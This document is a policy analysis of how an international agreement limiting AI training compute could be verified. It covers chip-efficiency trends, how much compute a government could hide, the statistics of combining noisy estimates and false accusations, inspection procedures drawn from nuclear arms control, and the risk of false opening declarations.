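Cooling equipment and electricity use reveal a facility's power, so a detection limit stated in H100e goes out of date as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of 1.6 times more performance per watt each year. Recent estimates for Google's Omaha site roughly agree. Estimated compute per megawatt rose 1.6-fold a year between the site's first and third buildings. Epoch AI projects that the whole site will go from 199,000 H100e at 237 megawatts in September 2026 to 904,000 at 395 megawatts two years later, or 1.65 times more compute per megawatt each year. Both growth rates depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips Google installs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a lower rate of 1.34 times a year, but for whole leading systems up to early 2025.

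The third Omaha building has about 1,400 H100e per megawatt. Starting from there and applying the rate of 1.6 for three years gives:

| End of | Compute in a 10 MW facility (H100e) | Power needed for 100,000 H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 14,000 | 71 MW |
| 2027 | 22,000 | 44 MW |
| 2028 | 36,000 | 28 MW |
| 2029 | 58,000 | 17 MW |

A facility at the classifier's 10-megawatt limit can therefore already hold more than the 10,000 H100e in *How to Catch a GPU*, and could hold almost six times as much by the end of 2029. At a rate of 1.34, it would hold about 34,000 H100e. Less efficient chips help the verifier because they need more power for the same compute. With equipment like Huawei's at Horinger, 10 megawatts would power fewer than 5,000 H100e, and a hidden site with 100,000 H100e would need 210 megawatts.

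A hidden site gains from this trend only if it gets new chips. If an agreement cut off the supply, the site would keep using its old chips, draw the same power, and become no harder to find. The table is therefore more useful for choosing when to start an agreement. A government that hides 10 megawatts of new equipment at the end of 2029 would have about four times as much secret compute as one that hides 10 megawatts of new equipment now.

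Better algorithms have an even larger effect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third every year. Over three years it would fall to about 1/27. Together with more efficient chips, this would reduce the power needed to less than 1/100, so a training run that takes 100 megawatts today would take about one. This assumes that both trends continue under an agreement and that the hidden project has access to the new algorithms.

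### When a hidden stock would matter

A hidden site of 100,000 H100e would be moderate in size by industry standards. It would have half the compute that Google Omaha has today and a fiftieth of what Epoch AI expects at Fairwater. A single cluster of 5,000 H100e would have a fortieth of Omaha's compute.

Whether that is enough to break an agreement depends on where the agreement sets its limits. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which four set a total number of operations above which training is banned. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24, Al Ramiah and colleagues 10^25, and both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre 10^27. With the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for utilization and number format, a hidden cluster would reach these limits in the following times:

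| Hidden compute (H100e) | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |

Satellites and electricity records are not enough to enforce the strictest limit, because a cluster too small for them to reveal could exceed it in a weekend. To exceed a limit of 10^27, a violator would need either several years or a site large enough to risk discovery.

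A hidden site of 100,000 H100e could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100e with 5 × 10^26 operations, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100s, which equal about 8,000 H100e. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing fivefold a year. If that has continued, a leading model now takes about ten times as many operations, and the same site would need a year and a half to train one. By then, competitors operating openly would have long since overtaken that model, unless an agreement had stopped them.

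AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A passage quoted in the discussion of the group's *Additional research for Plan A* estimates how much compute China could hide, assuming that it begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces its rules competently. With 80 percent probability, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e. This is far above the limits in *How to Catch a GPU*, partly because the scenario's deal comes later, when the world has more chips, and partly because the estimate covers all the diverted chips rather than those at a single site.

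The estimate also leaves out the chance that outsiders find the chips after they are diverted. At a single site, 1.5 million H100e as efficient as Omaha's third building would draw over a gigawatt, a range that Epoch AI considers hard to hide. If they were split among 15 buildings of 100,000 each, and each building had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, there would be a 79 percent chance that outsiders would find at least one. The team behind the scenario says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

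They still think the world could tolerate a hidden stock of this size. Even if it reached 1.4 percent, everyone else would have 70 times as much compute as the secret project. The plan lets legal compute grow but holds back research on algorithms, because new algorithms can leak to a secret project and new compute cannot. The secret project would therefore fall further behind each year.

One commenter objects that the share is the wrong measure. By a common estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100, so 1.5 million H100e might be enough for superintelligence if someone found the right algorithm. The commenter also asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and a project with enough compute would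 still need to find the algorithm. But the authors' confidence does depend on progress continuing to require large amounts of compute. If a few researchers could find a much more efficient method, a small hidden stock would matter a great deal.

The researcher Tom Davidson makes a different criticism, that the plan piles up "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, governments could quickly redirect all the legal compute to the research that the deal had held back. This danger comes from chips in known locations, and it could easily exceed the danger from hidden ones. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions restricting compute more and algorithms less as a possible remedy. A smaller legal stock would reduce the danger Davidson describes, but it would also make any hidden stock a larger share of the total. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100e would equal 1 percent of a legal stock reduced to 10 million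 H100e, and 10 percent of one reduced to 1 million.

According to the scenario, covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, because a secret project could then use its chips to run AI researchers as well as to train models. The deal in the scenario starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding, but the scenario describes an earlier start as preferable.

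## What a mismatch between a declaration and outside data proves

Suppose a government declares 1 million H100e and outsiders estimate that it has 1.2 million. The other 200,000 might be in a hidden facility, but the outsiders might also have assumed the wrong type of chip or made their estimate for a different date. If the country's stock is growing as fast as the world's, a two-month difference would be enough to explain the gap.

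### Why the economists' regression transfers poorly

Economists cope with noisy proxies by averaging over many cases. Martinez's regression had up to about 4,000 observations, so errors about individual countries largely canceled out. He could also treat the reports of the freest countries as roughly honest.

Nobody could assemble such a dataset for AI compute, because 82 percent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 is in two countries, the United States and China, according to Epoch AI. If both declared a total every year for five years, an economist would have ten observations. Country and year effects would use up six of them, and a separate slope for each country would use up two more, leaving two for judging how uncertain the result is. The economist would also have to choose which government to trust as the reference, and neither government would accept the other's declaration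 as the honest one.

Real differences between American and Chinese data centers would look like false declarations. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 840 H100e per megawatt of IT power at Google's Omaha site and about 480 at Huawei's Horinger campus. At Omaha's ratio, Horinger's power would support 143,000 H100e. An economist who used American sites as the reference would conclude that an accurate declaration of 81,000 concealed 62,000.

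The regression also estimates only the average bias of a group of governments, while verifying an agreement requires a verdict on one government in one year. Physical accounting, such as a material balance of chips or a measurement of a data center's power, can provide that verdict because it applies to a single country and doesn't require an honest country for comparison. But the verifier has to work out the size of the errors from engineering and company records, since it can't be estimated by comparing countries.

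Martinez found that governments' excess growth appeared only after they lost access to foreign aid. A verifier could similarly check whether the gap between declared and estimated compute widened once a cap took effect. If an outsider overestimates a country's compute by 20 percent every year, the gap will stay at 20 percent, but it will grow if the government starts hiding chips. It could also grow because the country began buying different types of chips, so a gap that widens after a cap would suggest hiding but not prove it.

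### Combining three estimates

Return to the government that declared 1 million H100e, and suppose that outsiders have three estimates of its stock. The numbers are invented, but the errors are of a plausible size. The usual way to combine such estimates is to give the more precise ones more weight:

weight = 1 / error²

combined estimate = sum of (weight × estimate) / sum of weights

combined error = 1 / √(sum of weights)

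| Source | Estimate (million H100e) | Standard error | Share of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade and production records | 1.3 | 0.30 | 33% |
| Satellite images | 1.2 | 0.25 | 48% |
| Electricity use | 1.1 | 0.40 | 19% |
| Combined | 1.21 | 0.17 | 100% |

The combined estimate is about 215,000 H100e above the declaration. All three estimates are above it, but on its own that is weak evidence that the declaration is false. If the declaration is accurate and each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, all three will be too high one time in eight.

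A common rule for deciding when a gap counts is the one-sided 5 percent test, which flags a gap only if an honest government would show one at least that large no more than 5 percent of the time. If errors are normally distributed, the gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors, or about 280,000 H100e here. The gap of 215,000 is 1.24 standard errors, which an honest government would reach or exceed about 11 percent of the time, so the test does not flag it.

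This calculation treats the three errors as independent. A correlation measures how closely errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always rise and fall in step. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined error is larger:

combined error² = 0.030 (the three errors separately) + 0.028 (their overlap) = 0.058

combined error = √0.058 = 0.24

The satellite estimate alone has an error of 0.25, so the other two sources now add almost nothing. Better weights would reduce the combined error only to 0.23 and would give the electricity estimate about 1 percent of the weight. The gap between the declaration and the combined estimate would have to reach about 400,000 H100e to count as evidence against the declaration.

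The same arithmetic shows how much a government could hide. The table assumes that the errors stay the same whatever the size of the real stock:

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Chance of a flag with independent errors | With a correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 14% | 11% |
| 200,000 | 31% | 21% |
| 400,000 | 75% | 50% |
| 500,000 | 89% | 66% |
| 700,000 | 99% | 89% |

If a government declared 1 million H100e and hid another 100,000, outsiders comparing the declaration with independent data would almost certainly miss the hidden compute. They would have a 90 percent chance of detecting it only if the government hid about half as much as it declared, or 70 percent as much if the errors are correlated.

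### Why the errors are correlated

Nobody has measured the correlation between these methods, and 0.5 is only an illustration. But the correlation is unlikely to be zero, because all three methods depend on assumptions about which chips the country has.

Satellite images and electricity records are the most closely linked. An outsider uses both to estimate power, then divides by the power that each H100e needs. Suppose the country has 1 million H100e and, as at Horinger, its equipment needs 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each one. An outsider who assumed 1.75 kilowatts would calculate 1.2 million from both the cooling equipment in the images and the electricity meters, even if both measurements of power were perfect. This kind of mistake is easy to make. In its work on chip clusters, Epoch AI could not find a rated power for some Chinese chips.

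An error in sales estimates can affect the estimates from trade, images and electricity, because Epoch AI's site estimates depend on the type of chip, which it often has to infer from sales. If outsiders overestimate how many advanced chips a country bought, their trade estimate will be too high. They will also assume that its data centers contain more efficient chips than they do, which raises the estimates from images and electricity.

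Published datasets also share inputs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) builds on the group's estimates of total chip sales, which covered the main chips of Amazon, AMD, Google, Huawei and Nvidia (You, Somala and Edelman, *Data on AI Chip Sales*, 2025). Any figure based on those estimates will also miss other designers' chips.

Epoch AI's two overlapping counts of chips smuggled into China show how much the assumption of independence can matter. In each count, the top of the 90 percent interval is nine or ten times the bottom. Averaging the counts as if their errors were independent reduces that ratio to 5.5. If the counts tend to be wrong in the same direction, the range should have narrowed much less.

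Epoch AI corrected for this problem in its count of chips on sale in China. It had divided 2025 into three periods, and separate random draws for each would have made the year's total look too certain, so it added a random shock that affected all three periods at once. A verifier could treat the type of chip the same way, by drawing one value and using it in every estimate.

It would be better for governments to declare the IT power of each site as well as its chips. A verifier could then compare the declared megawatts directly with the cooling equipment and the electricity records, and a wrong guess about the type of chip would not create a mismatch in either comparison.

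### How often an accusation would be wrong

A 5 percent test does not mean that 95 percent of accusations are right. The share depends on how many governments cheat. Suppose that 10 out of 100 do, and that the test catches 90 percent of the cheaters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest governments:

cheaters flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9

honest governments flagged: 90 × 0.05 = 4.5

share of accusations that are wrong: 4.5 / (9 + 4.5) = 1/3

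One accusation in three would be a false alarm. With the same test and other rates of cheating, the share changes a great deal:

| Share of governments that cheat | Share of accusations that are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% |

There is no record of cheating on agreements about AI compute, and the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the strongest verification systems for three kinds of nuclear treaty. Each system had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and had detected all of them. This suggests that cheating is rare, and therefore that a high share of alarms are false. However, the record would exclude any undiscovered violations, and governments may be more tempted to cheat on AI because they could also gain a large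 commercial advantage.

The 90 percent detection rate is also optimistic. In the example with three estimates and independent errors, it applies only to a government that hides about 500,000 H100e. If the cheating governments each hid 200,000, the test would catch 31 percent of them, and 59 percent of accusations would be wrong. Passing the test would also be weak evidence of honesty, since 7 percent of the governments that passed would be cheating, compared with 10 percent of all the governments tested.

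A stricter test reduces false alarms but misses more cheaters. If the verifier accepted only a 1 percent chance of flagging an honest government, the gap would have to reach about 400,000 H100e before it made an accusation, even if the errors were independent. One accusation in nine would then be wrong, but the test would catch only 71 percent of the governments that hid 500,000 H100e.

A second test helps more if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it is as good as the first and the verifier accuses only governments that fail both, fewer than 3 percent of accusations are wrong. But if half of the honest governments that fail the first test also fail the second, because both tests depend on the same guess about chips, more than 20 percent of accusations are wrong. The verifier should therefore choose a second test as different as possible from the first, such as having inspectors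 count chips.

### From a mismatch to an inspection

A mismatch often has an innocent explanation, so it is better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof of deception. The IAEA treats mismatches this way. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare what a state reports, what inspectors measure, and other information, including open sources. The analysts review each state's nuclear program about once a year.

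For the open sources, the agency built a database that twice a day collects news reports, company announcements, scientific articles, social media posts and images. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items for their assigned countries, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. The agency uses this material to corroborate or question the other two streams.

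Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar public database for AI, because they would not need any government's permission. It could include shipping records for computing hardware. Its users would have to watch for repetition, since fifty articles that quote the same estimate of China's compute count as only one piece of evidence. Krawec is less hopeful about compulsory inventories of the hardware in each data center, which would require an international body with the power to demand them.

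Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could respond to ambiguous findings, starting by asking for clarification. They cite earlier work on arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts for this purpose. In the example, the commission would first ask the government what date it counted on, which number format it used, and whether it included chips in storage. Any of these could account for 215,000 H100e.

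If the answers don't explain the gap, the two sides could exchange data. Suppose that the government supplies purchase records that reduce the error of the trade estimate from 300,000 to 100,000 H100e. The result could go either way:

| Revised trade estimate (million H100e) | Combined estimate | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 1.07 ± 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 1.25 | 1.24 ± 0.09 | 2.6 |

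In the first case, the suspicion largely disappears. In the second, the gap is hardly bigger than before, but an honest government would have such a gap less than 1 percent of the time.

Companies and governments may not want to hand over such records. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes ways to run agreed code on private data so that the other side sees only the result. In principle, the code could compare the serial numbers in Nvidia's sales records with those in a government's register and output only the ones that do not match. Harack considers current versions probably good enough for commercial data, but warns against relying on them if a country like the United States or China tried hard to break them.

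As a next step, Baker and colleagues propose a focused investigation, in which the verifier checks more chips, interviews more staff or directs more satellites at the suspicious area. Similarly, the IAEA can respond to an unclear result by recounting a nuclear plant's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. If doubts remain, the verifier could ask for access that the agreement would not normally allow. In an extreme case, it could demand that the government switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. A shutdown would stop any violation at declared sites, at a high economic cost, but would not affect hidden sites.

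A national mismatch does not show where the missing chips are. If sales records suggest that 300,000 H100e are missing, inspectors can recount the declared sites, but the chips may be elsewhere. According to Baker's history of nuclear verification, the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it politically easier to inspect suspicious sites, but the agency still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find them.

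The history of the nuclear test ban suggests that inspecting a building with unusually high power use would be harder than Scher and colleagues expect. They write that an inspection "should be straightforward" once outsiders have found such a building. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections of suspicious events. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

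Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Negotiators on AI could face a similar choice. If outside data pointed to ten equally suspicious buildings and one held hidden chips, three inspections would have a 30 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 70 percent chance. If the negotiators could not agree on a number of inspections, they might settle for covering only data centers large enough for satellites to find.

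Better measurement might not end the argument. Daley points out that the AI tools that help a verifier detect violations also help it infer unrelated secrets from the same data, which may make governments less willing to share any data. Domestic opponents of an agreement can also use any remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. Seismology has improved since 1963, and Baker describes an international network of 300 stations that monitors for nuclear tests. Yet the later treaty that would ban all tests and allow inspections of suspicious events is still not on track to enter into force.

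A government may refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a state that does not cooperate has something to hide. A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest governments rarely refuse. In the example with 100 governments, the odds are two to one that a government is cheating after the first flag. If 80 percent of cheaters and 20 percent of honest governments would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 67 to 89 percent. If 60 percent of honest governments would also refuse, perhaps because the building is on a military base, the probability rises only to 73 percent.

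*How to Catch a GPU* does not specify how to respond to a detected violation. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences. Otherwise they would have to set the threshold already knowing which country would exceed it. Baker and colleagues consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a government can't build up a large violation from many small ones that each stay below the threshold. Penalties with a one-in-three chance of punishing an honest government would have to be mild or easy to reverse.

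### The objection about opening declarations

All of this assumes that an agreement has a reliable starting point. Friedman disputes this because the parties would have to trust each other's opening declarations. *How to Catch a GPU* also expects most existing chips to come under monitoring through such declarations.

A false opening declaration is especially dangerous because later declarations can repeat it without any visible error. Suppose that a government has 1.2 million H100e but declares 1 million. Over the next year it openly adds 300,000, and then it declares 1.3 million. If inspectors use the government's own opening figure, the material balance works out perfectly:

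1.0 million + 0.3 million − 1.3 million = 0

The hidden 200,000 are missing from both the opening and closing stock, so they cancel out. Inspectors could repeat the calculation every year and never find a discrepancy.

Outsiders can answer Friedman by testing the opening figure against records that the declaring government did not create. Rapid growth makes this easier. If a country's compute stock grew 3.3-fold a year, about 91 percent of today's compute arrived in the last two years, so complete sales records for those years would cover most of it. Scher and colleagues propose collecting the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors for the previous few years. But under their draft, the complete records go to the domestic authorities, so a foreign verifier would need separate access.

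Investigators can already trace most AI chips to a corporate owner, but they can't always tell where the chips are, since a company may have data centers in several countries. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's figure of 98.5 percent of chips found. This implies far more precision than the example with three estimates, in which a government could hide a tenth of its declared stock and usually pass. Outsiders would need customer records and inspections as well as public data to reach that precision.

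The reply therefore answers the objection for large lies about imported chips, but it is weaker for small lies and for chips that a country makes itself. Friedman also lists things that no estimate of compute can test, including the standards of evidence, the bodies that settle disputes, and the other side's willingness not to use inspections for spying. He recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections, and concessions that each side can reverse. The nuclear record partly supports this advice, since Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had all followed weaker ones. A limited first agreement would also let outsiders compare their estimates with inspectors' counts and learn how large their errors are before much depends on the estimates.
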